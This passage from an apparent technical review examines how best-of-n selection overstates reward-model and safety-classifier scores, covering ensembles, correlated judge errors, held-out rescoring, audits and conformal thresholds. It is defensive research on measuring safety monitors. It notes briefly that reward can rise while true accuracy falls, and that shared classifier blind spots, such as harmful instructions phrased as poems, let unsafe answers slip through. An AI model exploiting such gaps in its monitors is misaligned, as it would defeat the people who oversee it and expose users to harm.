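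It is also unclear how well such estimates work in general. *RewardUQ* (2026) points out that most studies used a single method without systematically evaluating its uncertainty estimates. It compares common methods by how often they are confidently right or confidently wrong about which of two answers people prefer. A model counts as confident if the ranges it gives for the two rewards don't overlap. The model's size and starting point mattered most, and starting from a model already trained to score answers would probably have improved most earlier work.

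### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) treat unfamiliarity as a sign that a score may be wrong. Their method, caution, reverses a technique that encourages learning systems to explore by rewarding them for reaching situations they can't yet predict.

1. Take the hidden states that the reward model computes internally for typical answers to ordinary prompts.
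2. Train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce those hidden states from the same text.
3. For each new candidate, measure the predictor's squared error α. It should be small for familiar kinds of answer and large for unusual ones.
4. Return the candidate with the highest r − λα, where r is the reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The training needs prompts but no labels. InferenceTimePessimism, a rule from Huang and colleagues, limits how strongly selection can favour any high-scoring answer, whereas caution specifically lowers the scores of unusual answers.

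In the main tests, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and the predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K training questions. The table gives the highest accuracy reached with any number of answers and the accuracy with 512.

| | Reward alone | Penalty alone | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best n | 79.3% | 81.3% | 82.6% |
| GSM8K, n = 512 | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
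| MATH-500, best n | 11.5% | 13.6% | 12.3% |
| MATH-500, n = 512 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard, best n | 17.3% | 22.9% | 18.5% |
| BigBench-Hard, n = 512 | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution prevented most of the decline that occurred at large n when selecting by reward alone. On the two harder sets, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward worked best. Familiarity itself was a useful sign of a correct answer, so the penalty does more than correct for noise in the reward. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the answer's failure to follow the required format.

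Accuracy also depends on what the predictor learns to reproduce and how closely it fits. With the penalty at a strength of 0.8, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 candidates was 81.0%, but it was only 74.9% when the predictor had learned to reproduce the output of a random network. Fitting too well is a disadvantage because the predictor can then reproduce unusual answers too. The more powerful predictors had about half the training error of the simpler ones but gave slightly lower accuracy.

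Yu and colleagues expect caution to carry over to safety, but they tested it only on reasoning tasks. Familiarity may be a worse guide on safety tasks. If an attack makes 90% of a model's answers harmful, a harmful answer is typical. A predictor trained on helpful answers to ordinary questions might also rate a refusal as more unusual than fluent dangerous instructions, and the refusal would then receive the larger penalty.

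### Ensembles share errors

Another way to estimate σ is to measure how much an ensemble, a group of models, disagrees when scoring the same answer. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* with 25 reward models for each task and model size. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then trained five reward models from each.

All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more about best-of-n winners. Two models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time. Models from the same run scored each other's winners higher than models from other runs did, which suggests they had inherited some of the same errors.

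Averaging the scores of five models improved the choice of answers. On summaries of Reddit posts, the answers chosen by a single model beat the original model's answers 85.3% of the time on average, as judged by a larger reward model. Averaging five models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different runs raised it to 90%. Subtracting the standard deviation of the five scores from their average made little difference, so the models' disagreement added little information about which answers to distrust.

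The ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of a chatbot's answers contained lists, compared with 8% in the preference data, and summaries became twice as long. Every member rewarded these changes, so their scores didn't disagree in a way that would reveal the problem. This happened in training, which shifts a model's outputs much further from the original than best-of-n does. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* found a similar pattern on GSM8K.

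The reward in that 2026 paper came from several evaluators, and it kept rising while the model's actual accuracy fell.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a language model aligned to an ensemble of unbiased reward models approaches the best achievable true reward as the ensemble grows. If the reward models share a bias, the language model instead approaches the highest achievable biased reward.

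Shared errors also make disagreement between judges a poor basis for shrinkage. Suppose τ = 1 and five judges each have an error variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between any two. By the formulas in Afrin and Shihab, the error of their average score has a variance of 0.84. The judges' scores for one answer have a variance of only 0.2, so an operator who assumed independent errors would divide this by five and estimate the average's error variance as 0.04. The best of 16 candidates would score 2.40 above average, and the operator would shrink this to 2.30, although the real gain is 1.30.

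Afrin and Shihab tested averaging on 120 GSM8K questions with 32 candidates each. Averaging five judges reduced the overstatement by 0.107 compared with using single judges, on a scale where a correct answer counts as 1. The share of selected answers that were correct rose by only 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges, including a penalty for disagreement, picked clearly better answers than the plain average. But the language model solved only 3% of the questions, so the test could hardly have detected small differences.

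### Tests on safety scores

The experiments tested penalties and ensembles on maths, reasoning, summaries, factual accuracy and general helpfulness. None selected answers with a safety classifier and compared the corrected scores with human safety labels. The mathematics of shrinkage also applies to safety scores, but w and σ have to be estimated from safety labels and may differ between kinds of harm.

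To test this directly, researchers could estimate w from labelled pairs of answers to many prompts, including attacks. They would then shrink the winners' scores for several values of n and have people label those winners. If the corrected scores were accurate at n = 4 but too high at n = 64, the estimate of w from ordinary answers would not hold for the extreme scores that tend to be selected.

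## Does scoring the winner again remove the bias?

Another remedy is held-out scoring, which sets aside the winning score and scores the winner again on evidence that played no part in choosing it. This removes the overstatement if the new score doesn't share the first score's errors, but a second score for the same text usually shares some of them.

### Fresh data have fresh errors

Suppose a developer tests 16 prompts, each on its own 100 questions, and all 16 have a true accuracy of 70%. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so the highest-scoring prompt will score about 78%. If the developer then tests that prompt on 100 new questions, it will score 70% on average. The prompt won because its first questions happened to suit it, and the new questions are chosen independently of those.

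The new result can still be several points off in either direction, but it isn't biased. This holds for any number of candidates and any distribution of errors, and the developer doesn't need to know how reliable the scores are. However, the developer has to report the new result alone, because averaging it with the first would give 74%, which keeps half the bias.

### Untouched questions in self-improvement loops

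Hu and Tang measured the value of untouched questions in a study of Qwen models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters that rewrote their own instructions. They wrote down their hypotheses before the main runs. Each model started from a one-sentence instruction for one of three tasks: sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers (Banking77) or solving school maths problems (GSM8K). In each of 20 rounds, the model saw four of its mistakes and then wrote new instructions, and Hu and Tang used the same selection set of 16, 64 or 256 questions to decide whether it adopted one. They measured real accuracy on another 600 questions, which never influenced a choice.

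The table gives averages over eight runs, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Final score too high by, 16 questions | Final score too high by, 256 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

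The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The larger set also led to clearly better instructions on TREC, but not on the other tasks. On Banking77, the scores on 16 questions rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy hardly changed.

Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model that started from a good instruction, had the same problem. With 16 questions, it seemed to gain 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. GEPA, a widely used program for improving prompts, seemed to gain 25 points on each task when it started from its own best prompt, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

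Shrinkage worked well for single choices. With 16 questions, the best new instruction's measured advantage over the others in its round was 5.0 points too high on average, and shrinkage reduced this error to 0.6 points. The researchers could estimate the size of the error because it came from the small number of questions.

Shrinkage was less accurate for the total gain over a whole run. The table compares ways to report that gain when the selection set had 16 questions.

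| Source of the reported gain | Average error | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Selection questions | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Selection questions, with shrinkage | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 untouched questions | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 untouched questions | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 untouched questions | −0.1 | 4.4 |

With shrinkage, the errors nearly cancelled out over all the runs, but the average for a particular model and task could be 8.5 points too low or 5.8 too high. Each round reused the same questions, so the current instruction built up an error that affected every comparison with it. Shrinking the differences between new instructions can't remove that error.

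Testing the first and last instructions on 64 untouched questions took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number used in the search. But the real gain averaged only 6.2 points, and the typical error was 5.7 points, which is too large to tell whether a particular run helped. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

### Held-out checks as a rule for adopting changes

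A loop can also use a held-out check to decide which changes to adopt. Hu and Tang compared three stricter rules with the simple one. Select-then-confirm picks the best instruction on half of the selection set and adopts it only if it also beats the current one on the other half. The Bayesian rule uses earlier results to estimate whether a change really helps. The significance test requires strong evidence of improvement. These are the totals for 32 runs of each rule with 16 questions.

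| Rule | Changes adopted | Harmful changes adopted | Average real gain, compared with the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the best if it scores higher | 69 | 19 | – |
| Select, then confirm | 31 | 5 | −1.6 points |
| Bayesian rule | 50 | 15 | −2.1 points |
| Significance test | 3 | 0 | −5.1 points |

Select-then-confirm avoided most of the harmful changes, but it also missed useful ones because each half had only eight questions. The losses of 1.6 and 2.1 points are small enough that they could be due to chance, so the safest conclusion is that the stricter rules didn't help. In a separate analysis with new questions for every decision, the Bayesian rule beat the simple one.

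The confirming half also stops being fresh after the first round, because its results affect which instruction the next round starts from. Under select-then-confirm, the final scores on all 16 questions were still 10 to 18 points too high.

### Reusing one pool of questions

A developer with few labelled questions may not want to reserve some of them for a single final test. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIREN, a protocol that uses every question for both choosing and testing, but never for both at once.

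1. When the search for better prompts is over, freeze a shortlist and take a pool of questions that the search didn't use.
2. Split the pool in two at random. Score every prompt on the first part and give higher-scoring prompts more weight.
3. Score the prompts on the second part and take their weighted average.
4. Repeat with new splits and average the results. The experiments used ten splits.
5. Estimate the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the questions' contributions to the result many times.

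The team tested SIREN on maths and law questions with 11 language models and two search methods. The best prompt's score on the whole pool was 1.0 to 3.1 points too high on average, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average errors were between −0.20 and +0.08 points.

This comparison favors SIREN because it measures both methods against the expected accuracy of SIREN's own weighted choice, and the weights in the experiments were almost equal. The formula used gives prompts that score 26%, 30% and 34% weights of 32%, 33% and 35%. The target is therefore close to the accuracy of a prompt picked at random from the shortlist, so part of the apparent overstatement could be the best prompt's real advantage over the others. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the errors of the other methods include such differences.

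A developer who plans to use only the top prompt should pick a single winner in step 2. Picking one winner makes the uncertainty harder to estimate when prompts are nearly tied. In a simulation, intervals based on a single winner contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with at least 93.7% for the weighted version. The guarantees cover only the frozen shortlist, so a developer who adds a prompt after seeing the results needs new questions.

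### What counts as fresh for one answer?

In these studies, a candidate's score is wrong mainly because it comes from a small sample of questions, and new questions bring new errors. In best-of-n, each candidate is a single text, and its score is wrong because the classifier misjudges that text. The operator has nothing more to sample and can only have the same text judged again.

Suppose a second scorer's errors also have spread σ and correlate at r with the first scorer's errors across candidates for the same prompt. In the normal model, we can derive the remaining bias in three steps.

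1. The first score of the winner is too high by σ² m_n / √(τ² + σ²) on average.
2. If the first scorer's error on a candidate is e, the second scorer's error on it averages r · e.
3. The system chose the winner using only the first scores, so step 2 also applies to the winner. Its second score is therefore too high by r · σ² m_n / √(τ² + σ²).

The table shows the result for τ = σ = 1 and 16 candidates, where the first score is 1.25 too high.

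| Source of the second score | r | Overstatement that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The same classifier, with no random sampling | 1 | 1.25 |
| The same noisy judge, if 80% of its error variance is persistent | 0.8 | 1.00 |
| A different classifier with partly shared errors | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| A judge with unrelated errors | 0 | 0 |

The drop from the first score to the second is therefore a poor measure of the bias. With r = 0.6, the score falls by 0.50 on average, and an operator might mistake this for the whole overstatement when another 0.75 remains. With r = 1, the score doesn't fall at all, so the operator might think the first score was accurate. When r is below 1, dividing the average drop by 1 − r would give the full overstatement, but the operator can't learn r from the scores alone, for the same reason that they can't use scores to detect an error that all judges share.

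If the second scorer has a different error spread, σ′, the remaining overstatement is r · σ · σ′ · m_n / √(τ² + σ²). A second scorer with half the first's error spread leaves an overstatement of 0.50 even if r is 0.8, which is less than a scorer as noisy as the first would leave with r = 0.6. A more accurate second scorer can therefore reduce the overstatement more than a more independent one.

### How often do models make the same mistakes?

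*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. On 1,000 items from one dataset, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas the expected number would have been less than one if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

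With that average correlation, nine judges provide as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel.

These correlations are calculated from verdicts marked only as right or wrong, which carry less information than the underlying scores. If each model's error follows a bell curve and its verdict is wrong whenever that error passes some cutoff, then a correlation of 0.39 between verdicts that are wrong 32% of the time, as in Kohli's test, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between the errors themselves. By the formula above, a second judge whose errors were this correlated with the first's would leave more than half of the overstatement.

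Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for verdicts. Applied to safety, if two classifiers miss shares p and q of harmful answers and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

pq + ρ √(p(1 − p) · q(1 − q)).

In tests of 15 open models on true and false claims, the correlation between errors (ρ) averaged 0.25 for the models' written verdicts and 0.28 for probes of their internal states. If two classifiers each miss 20% of harmful answers and ρ is 0.28, 8.5% of harmful answers get past both. The second classifier then catches 58% of the harmful answers the first one missed, compared with 80% if their errors were independent.

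Using models from different families helped little. For one kind of probe, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another kind, the correlation also fell, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, the share varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, and Gorbett and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more than family.

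*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares several hundred models and finds that accurate models tend to share more of their errors. On the test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

A second judge's confidence may not help either. In a small test described in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers to hard science questions, and both were highly confident in them.

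There is less evidence about safety judges. *WAtcher* (2026) asked ten models to spot hazards in the planned movements of robots, and at least eight missed the same 26 hazards. Safe-Guard, a separate detector, caught 22 of those, so a checker built for the task can catch hazards that most general models miss. Checking robot movements is very different from judging text, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found shared mistakes among text judges too.

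Studies of text judges more often report agreement. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), judges from two companies rated the harmfulness of answers to 300 requests, with a kappa agreement of 0.88. If about half the answers were harmful, the judges disagreed on about 6%. The kappa doesn't show whether both were nearly always right or shared many mistakes. A second judge exposes a mistake only when it disagrees, so here it could expose mistakes on at most about 6% of the answers.

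### Rewording the judge's instructions

An operator with only one judge could reword the judge's instructions and score the winner again, which can change the score a great deal. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, gave seven models 15 versions of the same instruction for judging images and text. The probability a model gave that a single input was unsafe had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across the versions, depending on the model and dataset. The models also made more mistakes on the inputs whose scores varied most. For text, *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that wording alone could change the share of answers that one judge called harmful by 24.2 percentage points.

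Only some of this variation makes the second score's error independent of the first's. For example, a stricter wording may lower every candidate's score by the same amount, which leaves the winner's lucky error in place.

Other errors remain after rewording. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) finds that safety judges mostly apply the idea of safety they learned in training, even when the instructions define it differently. Weng and colleagues cite a similar result from *Safety-Flag*, the study of general-purpose models as moderators. Paraphrasing the policy changed false-alarm rates by up to 48 points, but the errors still leaned in the same direction in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. If 60% of a judge's error variance doesn't change with the wording, r is 0.6 and the second score in the earlier example is still 0.75 too high.

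Averaging several wordings may be more useful for improving the first score. When Weng and colleagues averaged all 15, the probabilities were more accurate than those from the best single wording in 13 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. Averaging three wordings gave 60% of the improvement that all 15 gave over a typical single wording. In best-of-n, averaging would reduce σ before the system chooses, so the winner should be safer as well as less overrated.

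### A second model trained on separate data

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that training the second classifier on separate data does not guarantee that its errors are independent of the first's. They study systems that use a model to predict the results of possible decisions, pick the decisions with the best predictions, and then use a model to estimate the benefit. That estimate equals the true benefit plus the evaluating model's average error on the chosen decisions. Separate training data make only the errors that come from chance in the data independent, and two models of the same type can share systematic errors whatever data they are trained on.

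In a simplified version of their first example, the benefit of a treatment rises steadily from 0 at a dose of 0 to 100 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. A straight line through zero, fitted to evenly spread doses, predicts a benefit of 99.5 at the highest dose, so the system chooses that dose, which has no benefit. The line's typical error over all doses is less than 6 points, so it would pass an ordinary accuracy test. A second line fitted to new data would be nearly identical, so it would give the same false prediction.

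Bastani and colleagues describe this model as well calibrated, but it is only loosely calibrated, because its highest predictions are badly wrong. The example is therefore consistent with the earlier result that selection doesn't bias a score that is calibrated at every level for each prompt.

The second example uses a model flexible enough to represent the truth. Refugees can go to city A or city B, and their chances of finding work depend only on their background. Nearly everyone in the data went to B, so the data barely show whether background matters in general or only in B. Regularization, a standard technique that keeps estimates stable when data are scarce, makes the model attribute half the effect to each possibility. The model then wrongly predicts that people with poor prospects will do better in A, and a model trained on other refugees makes the same error.

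The team also simulated a realistic version with 43 locations, in which no assignment of refugees could raise overall employment. The models' estimates still showed gains of around 60%. Checking the decisions with models retrained on resampled data removed most of the bias for one type of model but little or none for another. The resampled data overlapped with the original data, so the simulation didn't test fully separate data. The argument about separate data therefore depends on the two theoretical examples. Estimates based only on actual outcomes were unbiased, but they varied too much to be useful.

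The practice is common. Of 55 papers from one management journal that reported benefits from such decisions, 53 estimated the benefits with a model, and in 35 of those it was the same model used to make the decisions.

Safety classifiers could fail in the same way. Suppose two classifiers are trained on separate sets of examples, but both sets contain very few harmful instructions written as poems. Both classifiers may score such poems as safer than they are, and the second will then approve the poems that the first wrongly chose.

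### Choosing again with the second score

The argument for held-out scoring also requires that the second score not influence which answer the system returns. If the operator uses it to choose, errors that make an answer look safer also make that answer more likely to be chosen, so the second score tends to overstate safety too.

The table compares holding the second score back with averaging the two scores before choosing, again for τ = σ = 1 and 16 candidates.

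| Use of the second score | r | Gain in true safety | Overstatement in the reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Averaged with the first before choosing | 0 | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| Held back | 0.6 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Averaged with the first before choosing | 0.6 | 1.32 | 1.05 |

Using both scores to choose gives the user a safer answer, but the reported score is then less accurate than one that wasn't used to choose. An operator who mainly wants safer answers may reasonably prefer this. Extra judging can improve the choice a lot. When Landesberg had a judge compare two answers directly instead of scoring each one, it captured 61.2% of the possible improvement, up from 21.1%.

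A release threshold has the same effect as choosing again. Suppose every winner has a true safety of 70, and a second scorer makes unrelated errors with a spread of 10. Its scores correctly average 70. If the operator releases only the winners that it scores above 70, the released answers have an average second score of 78, although their true safety is still 70. To report their safety without bias, the operator needs a third judgment whose errors are unrelated to those of the first two scores.

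## Can labelled winners give a safety rate that holds?

An operator can avoid having to estimate the classifier's errors by measuring the safety of the winners directly.

1. Draw a random sample of the prompts that users send.
2. Run the whole system on each prompt, with the language model, classifier, n and release threshold that users will get.
3. Have a trusted judge label every answer that the system releases.
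4. Report the share of unsafe answers, with a confidence bound.

The labels don't depend on the classifier's scores, so the rate is right even if the classifier's errors have heavy tails or differ between prompts. The audit also measures the overstatement. If 300 winners have an average score of 97% and 279 of them (93%) are safe, the scores are about 4 points too high, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

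The measured rate is only as accurate as the labels. A second classifier used as the judge may share the first one's errors, and people miss some harm too. If the labellers recognise 80% of unsafe answers, a true unsafe rate of 1.25% will look like 1%.

### How many winners need labels?

If 1% of winners are unsafe, the chance that 300 independent winners are all safe is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. An operator who finds no unsafe answer among 300 can therefore be 95% confident that the unsafe rate is at most about 1%. In general, if none of N winners is unsafe, the bound is about 3/N. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, written for surgeons, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley. It also warns against treating a technique as safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

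An exact binomial calculation, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, also covers audits that do find unsafe answers.

| Unsafe answers among 300 winners | Observed rate | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |

Bounding the rate of a rare harm takes far more labels. An upper bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 labelled winners with no unsafe answers, and a bound of 0.01% takes about 30,000. The winners should also come from different prompts, because 30 winners for each of ten prompts are weak evidence about the other prompts users send.

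### When the bound lapses

The bound applies only to the system and population of prompts that were audited. In the earlier example of the misjudged top 1%, 15% of winners are unsafe with 16 candidates and 39% with 64, so an accurate audit at n = 16 would badly understate the unsafe rate if the operator raised n to 64. Replacing the classifier or the language model would also change the winners, because a new classifier makes different mistakes and a new language model writes different candidates.

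A change in the prompts has the same effect. In the earlier example of easy and hard prompts, about 16% of winners chosen from 16 candidates are unsafe when the two kinds of prompt are equally common. If 90% of prompts are hard, the unsafe rate rises to 28%, even though the system hasn't changed.

The average rate can also be low when the system often fails on one group of prompts. If 1% of prompts are attacks and the system gives an unsafe answer to 60% of those, the attacks add only 0.6 percentage points to the overall rate. A random sample of 300 prompts would contain about three attacks. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about statistical guarantees in general, that a limit on the average error is not a limit on the error in any particular subgroup. An operator who wants a 1% bound for attacks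 needs about 300 labelled winners from attacks alone, and the bound will cover only attacks like those in the sample.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

If the audited rate is too high, the operator can release only the winners that score above some threshold. Conformal and related methods use labelled examples to choose a threshold with a guarantee, without assuming a bell curve or any other distribution.

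1. Fix a target α for the unsafe rate among released answers, a permitted failure probability δ and a list of thresholds to try.
2. For each threshold, count the labelled examples that pass and the unsafe ones among them.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the unsafe rate among answers that pass, with a stricter confidence level to allow for the number of thresholds tried.
4. Use the lowest threshold whose bound is no higher than α. If there is none, release nothing.

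Guarantees that sound alike can limit different rates. *CORA* (2026), a system for agents that operate phone apps, limits the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and carried out. With 999 labelled actions and a limit of 1%, its rule allows a threshold at which at most nine are harmful and carried out. But if the agent carries out only 2% of its proposed actions, half of the actions it carries out could be harmful without exceeding the limit.

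If the unsafe rate μ starts above the target α, even a filter that withholds only unsafe answers must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all answers to meet the target, as Kotte (2026) explains in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* If 20% of winners are unsafe and the target is 5%, that minimum is about 16%. Kotte also tested whether thresholds for withholding answers, set on one dataset, met the target on another, using tasks such as extracting names and answering questions. In 16 transfers where the error rate on the new dataset started above the target, the thresholds missed the target 14 times.

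The source of the labels matters here as well. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies the output of a whole generation procedure, which goes back and rewrites passages that a guard model flags. That output is the right thing to measure, but the paper defines an answer's risk by the guard's rating, so an unsafe answer that the guard rates as safe counts as safe. The bound therefore applies to S. The same calculation with human labels would give a bound on T.

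### Why random answers don't represent winners

These methods assume that the labelled examples and the new answers are exchangeable, which means shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Selection breaks this assumption. In the example of easy and hard prompts, 7.6% of random answers that pass the classifier are unsafe, compared with 15.6% of passing winners chosen from 16 candidates. Given enough labelled random answers, the procedure would approve the passing score for a 10% target, but the system's unsafe rate would exceed that target by more than half.

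*Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites a drug discovery case in which a conformal method with a nominal error rate of 1% was wrong about more than 30% of the compounds for which it predicted only "active". Those are the compounds a chemist would want to pursue.

One solution is to judge the selected item only against labelled examples that the system would also have selected. To find them, the method swaps each labelled example in turn with the selected item and runs the selection again. If the system selects the example in its new position, the example joins the reference set. When the system picks the single highest score, the reference set contains the labelled examples that score above the best losing candidate.

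This doesn't apply directly to best-of-n with labelled answers from other prompts. The proof requires the labelled examples to be exchangeable with the winner once the other candidates are known, but the other candidates indicate how hard the prompt is. In the example of easy and hard prompts, the labelled answers that pass would still be safer than the passing winners.

The operator can solve the problem by treating each prompt and all its candidates as one example. They run best-of-n on each calibration prompt, label the winner and set the threshold from those labels. If the prompts are a random sample, their winners are exchangeable with the winner for the next prompt.

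An operator who has labels for random answers could reweight them instead. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each labelled example by how much more likely it is under the new conditions than under the old ones. Best-of-n makes an answer at percentile u about n·u^(n−1) times as likely, so with 16 candidates an answer at the 99th percentile gets a weight of 13.8 and a median answer gets almost none. The operator can find these percentiles by drawing and scoring more answers to the same prompts, which needs no new labels. But most of the labels then get very little weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 300 labelled random answers are equivalent to about 36 labelled winners at n = 16 and fewer than one at n = 1,000.

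### The minimum number of examples

A threshold procedure is valid if it has at most a δ chance of returning a threshold whose true error exceeds α. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) tested how useful this guarantee is when labels are scarce. The study used seven open language models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters and about 37,000 graded reasoning traces, which are the steps a model writes out on the way to an answer. Five kinds of scorer predicted whether a trace led to the right answer, including one that used the model's confidence in its own words and another that probed its internal states. The main tests used GSM8K maths problems, so they measured correctness rather than safety.

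Each model had only 67 to 158 labelled problems for setting the threshold, about as many as a person could grade by hand. Balaji calls a threshold that the procedure returns a certificate, and shows that there is a minimum number of examples below which it can't issue one. If a examples pass a threshold and none is wrong, the upper bound on the error rate is 1 − (δ/G)^(1/a), where G is the number of thresholds tried. Setting this equal to α gives

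a = ln(G/δ) / −ln(1 − α).

With α = δ = 0.10 and G = 20, a is 50.3, so at least 51 examples must pass with no errors. If 5% of the passing examples are wrong, which is half the target, the procedure needs about 195 passing examples. A safety target would usually be much stricter than 10%. For a 1% target with the same δ and G, at least 528 examples must pass with no errors.

### When a valid procedure is usually wrong

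Under the guarantee, issuing no certificate counts as a success. Suppose the procedure issues a certificate for 5% of possible sets of labelled examples, and every certificate is wrong. The procedure is wrong 5% of the time overall, so it is valid at δ = 10%, even though an operator should never trust a certificate it issues. In general, the chance that an issued certificate is wrong can be as high as δ divided by the probability of issuing one.

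In a simulation with known true error rates, Balaji found that this can happen. In one setting, the procedure issued a certificate in 0.4% of draws, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. Its overall failure rate was still below 0.3%. Most of the wrong certificates missed narrowly. Their median error rate was 4% to 12% above the target in relative terms, which for a 10% target would mean 10.4% to 11.2%. In another setting, with a better scorer and a looser target, the procedure issued a certificate in 56% of draws, and only 0.3% of those were wrong.

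On the real traces, with a target of three quarters of the model's ordinary error rate, 15 of the 21 main combinations of model and scorer produced a certificate in at most 10% of draws. Balaji improved on this by setting the thresholds with separate data and testing them in order, starting with the strictest one that enough examples were likely to pass and stopping when one failed. With this order, δ does not have to be divided by the number of thresholds. The average rate of issuing certificates rose from 10% to 28%, and the average share of traces accepted rose from 5% to 16%.

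### Certificates under best-of-n

Balaji then used the scorers to choose among up to 32 traces for each problem, with two of the models. Balaji set the threshold using random traces on half of the problems, then applied it to the winners on the other half. The target error rates were 16% for Qwen3.5-4B and 10% for Qwen3-4B. The table shows the error rate among accepted winners as a multiple of the target, for the four combinations that issued certificates often enough to measure.

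| Model and scorer | Certificates issued | 1 candidate | 8 candidates | 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, confidence | 3.1% | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 13.6% | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence | 9.3% | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 4.5% | 0.87 | 1.33 | 1.52 |

All four combinations met the target with one candidate, but three missed it with 32, and the worst had an error rate of about 15% instead of 10%. An operator who looked only at the overall failure rate would not have noticed, because it never rose above 5.6%. In most draws the procedure accepted nothing, and those draws counted as successes.

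The exact multiples are uncertain because the 1,000 draws were different splits of the same 149 or 243 problems, and one combination issued certificates in only about 31 draws (3.1%). But error rose in three of the four combinations, as the theory predicts.

Setting the threshold on winners restored the guarantee, but with 32 candidates the system then accepted at most 0.5% of winners on average in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, it accepted 22%. According to Balaji, this is because selection had lowered this model's error rate to 12%, below the target of 16%. But the paper's results table shows a smaller improvement, which would leave the error rate at about the target.

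Selection was not the only reason for the low acceptance rates, since the same procedure accepted between 2% and 9% of traces even with a single candidate. Only 74 and 122 problems were available for setting the thresholds. More labelled winners would help wherever some threshold truly meets the target. A plain audit of the winners, by contrast, always gives a bound, though it may be higher than the operator hoped.

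Balaji also applied the maths thresholds to other kinds of question without selection. The error among accepted traces exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task's ordinary error rate was above the target, and in none of the 27 where it was below. A certificate from ordinary prompts therefore gives little protection against a new attack that makes more of the answers harmful.

### Intervals for a single winner

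Economists have developed a correction that needs no new labels. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) consider a fixed list of options whose estimates have normally distributed errors of known size. Someone picks the option with the highest estimate and wants a confidence interval for its true value.

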